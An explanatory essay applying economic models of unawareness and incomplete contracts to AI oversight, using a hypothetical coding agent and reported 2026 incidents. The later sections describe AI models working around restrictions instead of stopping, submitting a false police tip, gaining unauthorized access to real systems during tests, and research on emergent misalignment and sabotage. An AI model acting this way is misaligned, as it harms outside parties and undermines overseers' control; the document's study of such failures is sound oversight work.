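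Misunderstanding can also begin before anyone signs. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) studies translation between the languages of two people with different awareness. In its example, one person describes oil prices in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, taken as equal to 15 dollars. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between 75 and 105 dollars, which the first person cannot express exactly. The *inner translation* is the broadest statement that stays within the original meaning, "between 80 and 100 dollars". The *outer translation* is the narrowest statement that covers all of it, "between 70 and 110 dollars".

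If only the person using yuan has considered that oil prices can be negative, "below 200 yuan" has an inner translation, "below 30 dollars", but no outer one, because no statement in the other person's language covers negative prices. The same could happen when a supplier states that its agent "may use external services", meaning that it may download packages or write to people. A developer who has thought only of downloads understands that part but has no statement that covers writing to people. The supplier and the developer might both approve the sentence and not discover the difference until the agent writes to someone.

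General words may still be worth using despite their drawbacks. Gennaioli and Ponzetto, in *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, find that the best contract in their model contains vague clauses even if courts are very imperfect. Rulings on those clauses create precedents, which allow later contracts to be more complete. A developer could get some of this benefit by recording each decision about what counted as "serious" and using the record to write the next set of requirements.

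### When a longer list creates a loophole

A contract that combines the two kinds of drafting, by listing every known danger and adding that the list is not exhaustive, may still fail. Chung and Fortnow show why in *Loopholes*. They begin with James Iredell, who in 1788 opposed adding a list of rights to the US Constitution because it would imply that the government could infringe any right not on the list. They also retell a story popular among economists, in which a homeowner writes an extremely detailed building contract but forgets to require a sound roof. When the roof leaks, the judge decides that someone so thorough must have considered leaks and accepted them.

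In the model, a legislator writes a law and a judge later applies it to a single action. There are a great many good actions and either one or two bad ones, with both numbers equally likely. The action the judge sees is equally likely to be good or bad. The legislator has had time to think of only one or two actions and knows that there are others. The law must include a general clause against unfair actions, and the legislator can also name particular actions at a very small cost.

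The judge must follow the list where it applies. For any other action, she can rule immediately or study the case. Studying gives the right answer with probability *p* but takes effort. Suppose *p* is 0.95 and the judge dislikes the effort as much as a 0.20 chance of making a mistake. Studying a case is then as bad for her as a 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 chance of making a mistake. The legislator has thought of one bad action and can choose between two laws.

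1. With only the general clause, an immediate ruling would be wrong half the time. The judge studies the case, and the chance of a mistake is 0.05.
2. If the legislator also names the bad action, at most one in five of the remaining cases is bad. Declaring such a case legal immediately costs the judge at most 0.20, so she does not study it. She makes a mistake if a second bad action exists, which has a probability of 1/2, and comes before her, which then has a probability of 1/4. The chance of a mistake is 1/8, or 0.125.

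The legislator therefore does better by leaving out a danger he knows about. Chung and Fortnow call this a *loophole equilibrium*. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing. The loophole equilibrium is the only one for some values of accuracy and effort. For other values, the legislator lists every bad action he has thought of.

They then let the legislator add a sentence saying that he has thought of only a little, and prove that a loophole equilibrium exists under exactly the same conditions as before. With the numbers above, the judge would not study the case even if she believed the sentence. With other numbers she would, but a legislator who had thought of more could add the same sentence just as easily, so it gives her no reason to believe that this legislator's list is especially incomplete.

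Chung and Fortnow assume that judges first ask whether the legislators had thought of a situation, then decide what the law's silence about it means. Their evidence includes an 1892 Supreme Court case about a law against bringing in foreign workers under contract. The law made exceptions for actors, singers and others but not for pastors, yet the Court ruled in favor of a church that had hired an English pastor. Chung and Fortnow charitably interpret the ruling to mean that the Court concluded the legislators had not thought of pastors, but they concede that the justices may have been favoring religion.

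The coding agent's requirements cover deletion in detail. A supplier or agent reading them might conclude that whoever wrote them was thorough and had no objection to outside contact, and a general clause at the end might not change that conclusion. Whether language models draw such conclusions from long lists of rules is an empirical question.

In the model, dropping the rules about deletion, or about any other known danger, makes sense only if the agent's judgment is right more than seven times in eight. If it were right only 80 percent of the time (*p* = 0.80), the general clause alone would lead to mistakes in 20 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent with the list. A developer who does not trust the agent's judgment should therefore list the known dangers, even if this makes the agent less careful about unlisted ones.

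The result also depends on the legislator ignoring the effort the judge spends studying cases. If the legislator gave that effort the same weight as the judge does, he could list everything he knew and trust the judge to study the right cases. A comparable conflict could arise with an AI agent if training rewarded it for finishing quickly while the developer wanted it to stop and think.

### Everything else as a single question

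When a developer knows that its list of possible events is missing something, part of the conception gap becomes an information gap. The developer can estimate the probability that something unlisted will happen and improve the estimate by counting surprises in earlier tests. The estimate may justify a smaller first test, more complete logs or working offline.

The possibilities within "none of the above" remain a conception gap. The developer cannot set an automatic alert without a pattern to look for, or limit the number of messages to outsiders without first thinking of messages. The calculation that favored working offline relied on the developer's belief that any surprise would come through the internet connection. Without some such belief, a probability of 0.03 for "none of the above" gives no reason to disconnect the agent rather than, say, limit its access to files.

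The 300-hour estimate is also a single value for losses that could be trivial or ruinous, so it falls well short of payoff foresight.

Even the count of past surprises depends on somebody noticing them. If the agent sends a support request and nobody reads the network log, the developer records the test as harmless and lowers the estimate for unlisted outcomes.

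## Contract terms that bring missing possibilities to light

A developer who suspects that the requirements leave something out can try to find out what it is. If a supplier or an outside tester has already thought of outside contact, the developer has to give them a reason to mention it. If nobody has thought of it, somebody has to discover it. Economists have designed contracts that encourage disclosure, mostly for construction and finance, and computer scientists have studied when the discovery problem can be solved. The applications to AI oversight below are again extrapolations.

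### Paying the only person who reports a flaw

A contractor can profit from a flaw in the client's plans by keeping quiet about it until the contract is signed. *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Herweg and Schmidt, 2018) gives the example of escalators at Berlin's new airport, which the planners had made two feet too short. The construction company pointed this out only after winning the contract, and asked for a steep price increase to fix it. The airport company refused, and the escalators now need three extra steps to reach the floor.

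Suppose the developer wants to hire one of two firms to build a test environment for the coding agent, and the plans leave the internet connection open by mistake. As invented numbers, say the developer loses 100 if nobody fixes the flaw, and fixing it costs 10 before the contract is signed or 40 once work has begun. A firm that wins the contract and then reveals the flaw can bargain over the gain from fixing it, which is 100 − 40 = 60. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the firm gets half, or 30.

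Suppose the developer holds an auction in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. A firm that has spotted the flaw will keep quiet and bid 30 below its cost. If its cost is 220 and its rival's is 200, it bids 190 and wins, so the higher-cost firm does the work and the late repair wastes another 30. If its cost is 240 instead, it bids 210 and loses, and the flaw stays in the plans.

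Herweg and Schmidt's remedy has two stages. In the first, the firms report any flaws to a neutral arbitrator, who checks each one and estimates what it would cost. If only one firm reports a flaw, it receives what it could have earned by hiding the flaw, winning the contract and renegotiating, which is 30 in the example. If both firms report the same flaw, neither gets anything, because neither could have profited from hiding something its rival was going to reveal. In the second stage, the developer corrects the plans and holds the auction.

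The reward rule applies to whatever the firms report, so the developer doesn't have to describe possible flaws in advance. But the arbitrator must be able to recognize a flaw once someone points it out, and estimate its cost without bias. Outside contact would often meet this condition, since a tester could show the arbitrator the network log. A report that the agent behaves differently when it detects a test would be much harder to verify, and the cost of that flaw would be even harder to estimate.

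A developer could use a similar scheme to pay outside testers for novel findings. Testers who are not bidding for a contract lose no renegotiation profit by reporting what they find, so the reward would instead have to compensate them for the work of searching. Herweg and Schmidt find that their basic reward gives firms too little incentive to search, and they propose a more generous version. If only sole reporters are paid, testers who know one another and find the same flaw could agree that only one will report it and then split the reward. Rewarding the AI system for reports would be riskier, because it might learn to cause problems and then report them.

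### Giving the expert a veto

Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, does without an arbitrator. In his model, a decision maker can describe only some of the possible contracts, while an expert can describe more of them. They proceed in rounds:

1. The decision maker proposes a contract.
2. The expert may reveal new possibilities. If the expert reveals nothing, the current contract takes effect.
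3. The decision maker uses what they have learned to propose a new contract. If the expert accepts it, it replaces the old one and they return to step 2. If the expert rejects it, the old contract takes effect.

Piermont gives the example of an investor who has never thought about exchange rates and a broker who has. The exchange rate is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and there are three assets.

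| Asset | Investor's payoff, favorable rate | Investor's payoff, unfavorable rate | Broker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The investor knows only the average payoff of each asset, which is 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. He therefore chooses B, and the broker gets 2. If the broker mentioned exchange rates and the investor could then choose freely, he would hold A when the rate is favorable and B when it is not. His average payoff would rise to 5, but the broker's would fall to 1, so the broker does not mention exchange rates.

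Under Piermont's procedure, the broker can mention exchange rates safely, because she can reject any contract that pays her less than 2. The investor's best acceptable proposal is C when the rate is favorable and B when it is not, which gives him 4 and the broker 3. (Piermont's text names a different contract at this point, but this is the one his payoffs imply.)

The investor does give up some of his payoff in return for the broker's help. Suppose he has not heard of B either, and starts with A, which gives him 2 and the broker nothing. If the broker revealed everything at once, he would get 5 and she would get 1. She does better to reveal B first, which raises her guaranteed payoff to 2, and to mention exchange rates in the next round. The investor again ends up with 4 and the broker with 3. When the agent in Auster and Pavoni's delegation model could propose options later, it hid more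 at the start. The broker also holds back at first, but further rounds bring out everything she knows.

Piermont proves that this procedure can produce any outcome that a scheme relying on voluntary disclosure can produce. He also shows that a decision maker who wants the best worst-case result should act in each round as if the expert had nothing more to reveal, and propose the best contract that the expert will accept. The decision maker can do this without any idea of what is missing. But if the decision maker cannot commit to honoring the expert's veto, no scheme can guarantee full disclosure. Piermont thinks it unlikely, for example, that a politician drafting a law could credibly promise a scientific adviser a veto over later drafts.

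In AI oversight, the equivalent would be a duty to reopen the terms whenever the supplier discloses something new, with a promise that the new terms will not leave the supplier worse off. This could go badly wrong if, for example, the supplier reveals that its agent sometimes contacts outsiders and the developer proposes to forbid such contact. If the ban would cost the supplier money, the supplier can reject it and keep the old contract, which allows outside contact.

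The investor doesn't face this danger, because he already knew B's average payoff and learning about exchange rates doesn't make B look worse. He has something close to the payoff foresight that the irrelevance theorem requires. The developer doesn't, because she hadn't accounted for losses from outside contact at all. She could promise to protect only the supplier's fee and stay free to tighten the agent's permissions, but a supplier that profits from broad permissions would then have a reason to stay silent again.

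Piermont's results also require the expert to be able to describe every contract the decision maker can. He reports that when each side has concepts the other lacks, there may be no scheme that gets both to disclose everything and always leads to an efficient contract. A developer and a supplier could easily be in this position, since the developer knows its own databases and the supplier knows the agent.

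### Pooling what several parties have thought of

In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Pram and Schipper (2025) allow each party to have thought of different possibilities, and use payments between the parties to get them to share what they have thought of. The paper builds on the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism*, a standard method for making group decisions when only the parties know what each outcome is worth to them. The parties report how much they value each outcome, and the mechanism selects the one with the highest total. In its best-known form, each party then pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. A party's own report affects what it pays only by changing the outcome, so it gains nothing by misstating its value.

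However, what a party pays depends on the others' reports, and telling the others about a new possibility can change those reports. Pram and Schipper show the problem with an example of two bidders, who are given invented identities here. Two teams at the developer's company want the same security reviewer for a week. Team 1 has thought of outside contact and values the reviewer at 2. Team 2 has not thought of it and values the reviewer at 1, but would report a value of 3 if it had.

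In a Vickrey auction, the simplest case of the mechanism, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Team 1 wins, pays 1 and gains 1, although the reviewer would be more useful to team 2. If team 1 had mentioned outside contact, team 2 would have bid 3 and won, and team 1 would have gained nothing. Team 1 therefore bids honestly but does not mention outside contact.

Pram and Schipper's solution is to let the parties report more than once:

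1. Each party reports its values or costs, along with the considerations behind them.
2. A mediator combines all the considerations and announces the full list to everyone.
3. Each party extends its report to cover the full list, and may add further considerations.
4. The mediator and the parties repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes their report. The mediator then selects the outcome with the highest total value.

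The parties make the usual payments. If a single party was the first to report everything on the final list, the others also pay it a reward large enough to cover the most it could have lost by speaking up. They share the cost equally.

In the example, team 1 could have gained at most 1 by staying silent, so its reward is 1. Team 2 gets the reviewer, pays 2 under the usual rule and pays 1 to team 1. Team 1 gains 1 whether it speaks or not, so it no longer has a reason to hide what it knows. Pram and Schipper prove that, as far as each party can foresee at the time, a full and honest report is at least as good for that party as any other report, whatever the other parties do. If everyone reports this way, the process takes at most three rounds.

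*Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025), a shorter version of the paper, illustrates the pooling with two firms bidding for a project. Suppose the project is an audit of the coding agent. Each firm has overlooked one part of the work and adds the cost of that part only after the mediator's announcement.

| Part of the audit | Firm 1's cost | Firm 2's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing deletions | 23 | 19, added in round 2 |
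| Reading the network log | 41 | 38 |
| Interviewing outsiders the agent contacted | 16, added in round 2 | 29 |
| Total in round 1 | 64 | 67 |
| Total in round 2 | 80 | 86 |

Both totals in round 1 are too low because neither covers the whole audit. Under Pram and Schipper's procurement version of the mechanism, firm 1 eventually wins and receives the second-lowest bid, 86. Neither firm earns a reward for disclosure because neither came up with the full list alone.

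In the general version, a party can lose money because somebody else raised a new consideration. In another of Pram and Schipper's examples, a party expects to win nothing and pay nothing, but ends up paying 3 for something worth 2. Anyone who suspects they have overlooked something might therefore refuse to join. The procurement version avoids this problem by having the buyer pay for the disclosures, so no bidder can lose money.

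A developer could use this method with several suppliers, auditors and internal teams, as long as a neutral mediator passes everything on. It would suit an audit better than a dangerous discovery, because if one tester finds a way to make the agent attack outside computers, announcing it to every bidder may do more harm than good. The parties must also be able to work out their new costs as soon as they hear the full list, which Pram and Schipper concede can take substantial effort. They also suggest ignoring irrelevant possibilities when calculating payments, to address the worry that parties will raise them to earn rewards.

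Even a perfect mediator can pool only the possibilities that somebody has already thought of. If no supplier, auditor or team has considered outside contact, it won't appear on the final list.

### Paying to think before signing

One response is to think harder before signing. In Jean Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009), a buyer and a seller know of a standard design and know that a different one may suit the buyer better. They can put effort into looking for the better design before they sign. If they miss it, they sign a contract for the standard design, discover the problem later and renegotiate at extra cost.

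In the test environment, for example, suppose neither firm has spotted the open internet connection, but the developer knows from experience that such plans contain a flaw of this size with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the flaw will come to light once work has begun, and that the contract price is the same either way. If the developer finds the flaw early, it gains 100 − 10 = 90 from the repair. If the flaw comes to light late, the developer gets only its half of the 60, which is 30. Finding the flaw early is therefore worth 60 to the developer. Half of this is the 30 that a late repair would waste, and the other half comes at the other firm's expense.

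A review that was sure to find any flaw would thus be worth 0.2 × 60 = 12 to the developer, but only 0.2 × 30 = 6 to the developer and the firm together. If the review costs 9, the developer will pay for it even though it wastes 3 overall. Tirole concludes that contracts can be too complete, because people think partly to protect their share of the gains. In AI oversight, contracts could instead be too incomplete when losses fall on outsiders such as the payment company, since a developer has little reason to spend money foreseeing losses it doesn't bear.

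The calculation works because the developer already has a probability for the flaw, a value for repairing it and a price for finding it. Tirole's buyer does not know what the better design is, but knows that one might exist and roughly what it would be worth. The model therefore treats the gap as missing information about a known kind of flaw. This is reasonable for a developer who has seen enough similar plans to budget for review. A developer who has never suspected that the plans might be incomplete has no probability of a flaw, such as the 0.2 used here, to put into the calculation.

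### When exploration will find what is missing

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study discovery by trial and error. They use the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in steps. At each step the decision maker is in some state and chooses an action, which brings a reward and leads to the next state with certain probabilities. In the paper's version, the decision maker does not know all the available actions but realizes that some may be missing. An added action, *explore*, may reveal a new action and otherwise changes nothing.

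The developer could explore by asking a tester to spend a session trying whatever comes to mind. The missing action could be a safeguard, such as blocking outgoing messages, which the developer can't use until somebody thinks of it.

Let *D*(*j*, *t*) be the probability that the *t*-th exploration in a given state reveals a new action, when *j* actions are still missing there and all earlier explorations have failed. Halpern and colleagues assume that this probability does not fall as *j* rises. Whether the decision maker can learn to act well then depends on whether the following sum is infinite:

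*D*(1, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + *D*(1, 3) + …

If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX learns to act near-optimally, meaning that it gets as close as desired to the best achievable average reward, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If the sum is finite and every term is below 1, no algorithm can guarantee this. In some of the situations that fit what the decision maker knows, every algorithm falls short of the best reward by at least a fixed amount. This negative result assumes that there are at least two states, that some action is still missing, and that the highest possible reward is more than the known actions can earn on average. If there is only one state, the sum uses *D*(*j*, *t*) instead, where *j* is the actual number of missing actions.

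Suppose there is one state and one missing safeguard, and each session has a 2 percent chance of revealing it. Learning works in this case because the sum 0.02 + 0.02 + … is infinite. URMAX explores each state until the sum of the discovery probabilities reaches ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is the number of states and δ is the risk of failure that the decision maker will accept. With *N* = 1 and δ = 0.04, the threshold is ln 100, or about 4.61, which takes 231 sessions to reach. The chance that none of them reveals the safeguard is 0.98<sup>231</sup>, just under 1 percent.

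Learning fails if *D*(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. The first session then has a 1 in 4 chance of success, the second 1 in 9, the third 1 in 16, and so on. These add up to only about 0.64. The probability that the first *t* sessions all fail is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(*t* + 1)<sup>2</sup>) = (*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1))

However long the testers continue, the probability that they still haven't found the safeguard is more than 1/2, even if the developer knows that exactly one is missing and how valuable it is.

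A falling chance of success does not always have this effect. If *D*(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1), the chance falls more slowly, the sum is infinite, and the probability that *t* sessions all fail is 1/(*t* + 1). The table shows the probability that the safeguard is still missing.

| Sessions | *D* = 0.02 | *D* = 1/(*t* + 1) | *D* = 1/(*t* + 1)<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
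| 100 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

The speed of learning depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum of the first *T* terms grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *T*, learning takes *polynomial* time, rising no faster than some fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and 1/δ. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of *T*, learning takes exponential time, which soon becomes impractical.

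After ten sessions, the search that is bound to stall looks much better than the one with a steady 2 percent chance. Expert testers who try their best ideas first may likewise make discoveries quickly at first and then almost none. Halpern and colleagues point out that the chance of a discovery stays constant when someone picks tests at random from a finite, well-understood set, as in learning to fly a model helicopter. A developer could therefore combine expert and random testing. But random testing finds only what the set contains, and nobody has a complete list of what a coding agent might do with an internet connection.

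The developer would also need to know *D*, which is hard to estimate for a new kind of AI system. The number of missing actions, *j*, can matter too. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in an earlier version of *MDPs with Unawareness*, give an example that drops their usual assumption about *j*, so that each discovery becomes harder when more actions are missing. In this example, the probability that *t* explorations all fail is *j*/(*t* + *j*). If the developer knows that at most 10 actions are missing, the probability that 190 sessions all fail is at most 10/200, or 5 percent. But if 1,710 were missing, the same 190 sessions would all fail with probability 0.9. A long run of failures is therefore not very reassuring unless the developer knows an upper limit on the number of missing actions.

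Finally, in the model, exploring takes time but does no other harm. In practice, an open-ended test of a coding agent could do harm by sending a message to the payment company. Disconnecting the agent would prevent this, but then the testers wouldn't see what it does with a connection.

### When surprises stop

People can discover new possibilities by seeing what others do, as well as by deliberately exploring. Schipper's *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) examines the consequences. With unawareness, an equilibrium may not last, because a player who sees an unfamiliar action will understand the game differently the next time they play.

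Schipper therefore models a *discovery process*, in which the players start each new round aware of whatever they discovered in the last one. He proves that every game in his framework has a discovery process with rational players that leads to a *self-confirming game*, in which the players discover nothing new. This game has an equilibrium where everything the players observe matches their beliefs. They may still be wrong about things they never observe and unaware of actions that nobody takes.

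A test routine that looks only for deletions could stop producing surprises. A duty to reopen the terms after every surprise would then have no effect. The contract could instead require new testers, unfamiliar tasks and a full reading of some randomly chosen logs every few months. The developer can write such a clause without knowing what the testers will find.

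## Sorting real gaps in AI oversight requirements

The coding agent that wrote to a payment company was imaginary, but in 2026 AI systems did act on real outside parties during tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published accounts of several cases, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The evidence rarely supports the conclusion that the people who designed these tests never thought this could happen, and in some cases it suggests that they did.

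### Five explanations for a missing clause

A clause can be missing for at least five reasons, and different evidence would support each. Economists have not published a test for distinguishing these reasons in oversight documents, so the one below is based on their definitions.

| Explanation | Did the writer have the possibility in mind? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Judged unlikely | Yes | A forecast or meeting note that gives it a low probability |
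| Unverifiable | Yes | A draft clause that somebody deleted because nobody could check compliance |
| Too costly to write down | Yes, or at least the fact that more cases existed | A stated limit on scope, or a decision to cover only the commonest cases |
| Known to colleagues but not to the author | No | An earlier paper or email by somebody who never saw the draft |
| Conceived by nobody | No | No trace in earlier papers and drafts, and recorded predictions that leave it out |

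If colleagues knew but the writer did not, the writer had a conception gap but the organization did not. Showing the draft to more people might have closed the gap.

The omission alone says almost nothing about which explanation is right, because all five lead to the same document. Suppose an investigator starts by giving each of them a probability of 0.2. The investigator then searches the old papers and drafts for any mention of the possibility. If somebody had conceived of it, the search would find a record with probability 0.6. A search that finds nothing raises the probability of "conceived by nobody" only to

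0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.38

A single dated record would reduce it to zero, so showing that somebody had thought of a possibility is much easier than showing that nobody had.

The answer also depends on how finely the investigator describes the event. Probably nobody had imagined a particular message to a particular company on a given Tuesday, but plenty of people had imagined an AI system doing something harmful online. A sensible description is as detailed as the clause that would have prevented the event, such as "do not send messages to people outside the company".

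Changes made after an incident are also weak evidence. An incident shows that something can happen, which a mere mention of the possibility does not, so it can change the mind of someone who had considered the possibility and thought it unlikely.

### Restrictions that somebody had already written

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude: running commands on outside servers, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in one of its own tools. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal real-world impact. It calls most of them "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of the term, which is that Claude "works around a restriction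 instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

Whoever sets a restriction has thought about what it forbids, so in most of these cases the requirement existed but failed. There may still have been a conception gap about the route Claude took, but not about what the restriction was meant to prevent.

One case is closer to the coding example. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip there. The tip went into the site's records as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it in October, when Anthropic told them.

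Compliance with the missing clause could have been checked, since the police found the tip as soon as they knew to look. A short clause such as "do not submit forms on real websites" would have been enough, although thinking of it might have taken some effort. Fortune also mentions a separate incident in which the model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, which suggests that somebody had considered submission in that case. If they did so before July 18, "known to colleagues" is a serious candidate for the Philadelphia case. The dates of both sets of instructions would help to settle this.

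The broader danger was already on record. Futurism quotes the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The card defines "reckless" behavior as ignoring "commonsensical or explicitly stated safety-related constraints". Someone who wrote that definition must have been aware that Claude might overstep, though they may never have connected the idea with police forms.

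Many of these tests were deliberately connected to the internet. Park (2026) explains in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of the report, that web-search tasks are hard to simulate realistically offline, and that developers run public benchmarks on the live internet to compare results. According to Park, Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. This is useful advice about which clauses to add, but it doesn't explain why they were missing.

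### A connection that should have been off

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

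Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. So somebody had thought about internet access but was wrong about it. Like Holliday's investor, this person was certain of something false, and the basic lattice model cannot represent false certainty.

"Known to colleagues" may also apply here, across two organizations. If the partner knew the connection was on and assumed Anthropic knew too, one question from either side would have cleared this up. If both believed it was off, somebody would have had to test the connection to find out. Messages between the two from before the tests could show which was the case.

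Anthropic's search for further cases also had a gap. It first used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online, but the scan missed others in which Claude had internet access. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

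The UK AI Security Institute's case looks similar from outside but belongs in a different category. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a challenge on a simulated network and deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

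These testers knew about the connection, but it is unclear whether they had considered that the model might misuse it. The institute no longer enables access by default, but that change doesn't show that the possibility of misuse was new to it. A tester who had put the chance of misuse at 1 percent per run would have expected fewer than one such run in 43, so nine would be ample reason to change the practice. A risk assessment from before the test would be better evidence of what the testers had considered.

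### A result that few researchers expected

The best candidate for "conceived by nobody" is a research finding rather than an incident. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. Few people writing test protocols at the time would have had a reason to check a model's general attitudes after narrow retraining on code.

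In this case, the team recorded other researchers' expectations before publication by asking them how surprising various possible results would be. Those researchers found the actual results highly surprising.

Surprise does not establish unawareness, because a person who had considered the effect and given it a probability of 0.001 would also be surprised. The researchers judged results already described to them, so their ratings don't show whether they would have thought of the effect themselves. An open question such as "What else might change in a model trained on this code?" would be a better test. If nobody's answer included general hostility, that would be fairly good evidence that the idea had not occurred to them. That evidence would still not cover researchers outside the survey, and the broader idea that training on one task can affect behavior on another was certainly not new.

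### Categories that a safety policy leaves out

The leading AI developers publish frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Google DeepMind's first version, from May 2024, had no category for harmful manipulation, and a version from September 2025 added one. The company's own researchers had published tests of persuasion and deception in March 2024, two months before the first version, so this gap was not "conceived by nobody". Someone who compared only the two frameworks could miss this. The drafters may have thought manipulation less urgent than other risks, or too hard to measure.

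Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar history. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that the policy had so far come into force mainly for risks of human misuse. They assessed the risk from misaligned models as practice for obligations that might apply later, so they were already aware of what those obligations would concern.

Explicit exclusions are even clearer, because nobody can exclude a risk by name without having thought of it. The full version of that report covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself, and explicitly excludes threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing is central. Anthropic also lists sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as out of scope.

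A dated record of changes can show when a writer noticed a gap. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. Three days later, the company clarified that some passages concerned failures similar to those it had already found in the model, "not all future alignment risks". The edit doesn't name any missing risk, but it shows awareness of unawareness, or at least a wish not to claim too much.

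### Rules for risks that are not on the list

Current rules deal with unlisted risks partly through broad wording and partly by requiring somebody to look for them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does both. Developers can use this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks from the model, drawing on information about similar models, serious incidents and near misses. Their testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behavior.

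This does not depend on the drafters having thought of everything, but it works only as well as the reports it draws on. A developer that never notices an outgoing message has no incident to report, so other developers learn nothing from it.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, committed OpenAI to a continuing process for identifying "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge". In effect, this makes somebody responsible for risks outside the listed categories. The phrase "as they emerge" is a weakness, because some risks may become visible only by causing harm.

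Broad wording also has limits. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic defines the threat as a model with powerful access inside an organization that uses it to "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with that organization's systems or decision-making". This covers many acts that nobody has listed. It would probably not cover a false tip to a police department, because the tip would harm a different organization.

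Collecting examples can make broad wording more useful. In a set of case studies of misbehavior by AI agents, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. It presents these cases as concrete examples of otherwise abstract threats, so that developers can measure similar failures. The examples give testers a better idea of what "tamper" means, though they may also draw attention away from failures unlike them.

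### Do the models just assume the answer?

*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), an essay by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, appears to be the closest anyone has come to applying unawareness models to AI oversight, although it argues against trying. Carlier and Davidson ask what economic models of principals and agents imply about accidents with advanced AI. In the accidents they have in mind, a designer gives a powerful system a simple goal, and the system pursues it by a catastrophic route that the designer never considered.

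Carlier and Davidson point out that the vast majority of principal-agent models assume the principal knows every action available to the agent. These models rarely predict disaster, but that isn't reassuring, because their assumption rules out disasters caused by actions the principal didn't know were possible.

They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an AI system that controls the climate. Garrett replied that such a case is easy to model. In his example, the principal rewards lower carbon dioxide emissions and thinks that capturing carbon is the only way to achieve them. If a chemical reaction would also lower emissions but indirectly kill everyone, "she could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". Garrett suggested that economists may have paid little attention to such unawareness because the conclusion is so immediate. He added that nobody should read economists' work as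 showing that such incentives cannot arise.

Adding unawareness to the models would not help much, Carlier and Davidson argue, for three reasons:

- The result follows too directly. In one paper they describe, an employer does not realize that a worker can raise short-term performance at the expense of later profits. The worker does so, and the employer loses.
- The real uncertainty is whether the principal will overlook a catastrophic action, and the modeler decides that in advance. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that simple terms in a system's objective would easily prevent harmful actions. No agency model could tell LeCun whether those terms covered everything.
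- Nobody knows what actions a superintelligent system might have, so any list of them is speculation.

Later work has weakened the complaint about direct results. Francetich and Schipper found that when the principal has overlooked some costs, an agent may reveal the high ones and will hide the low ones. In Auster and Pavoni's model, letting the agent propose options later can leave the principal worse off. Both results depend on what the better-informed party gains by speaking, so neither follows directly from the assumption that the principal has missed something. Garrett's example leaves out that incentive.

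The other two reasons still hold. We cannot use a theorem about disclosure to estimate how likely a developer is to have missed something, or what it missed. But a developer choosing a procedure may not need to know. Herweg and Schmidt's reward for reporting flaws, for example, works the same way whatever the flaw is, as long as an arbitrator can recognize it. The objection is therefore much stronger against using these models to forecast accidents than against using them to design disclosure rules.

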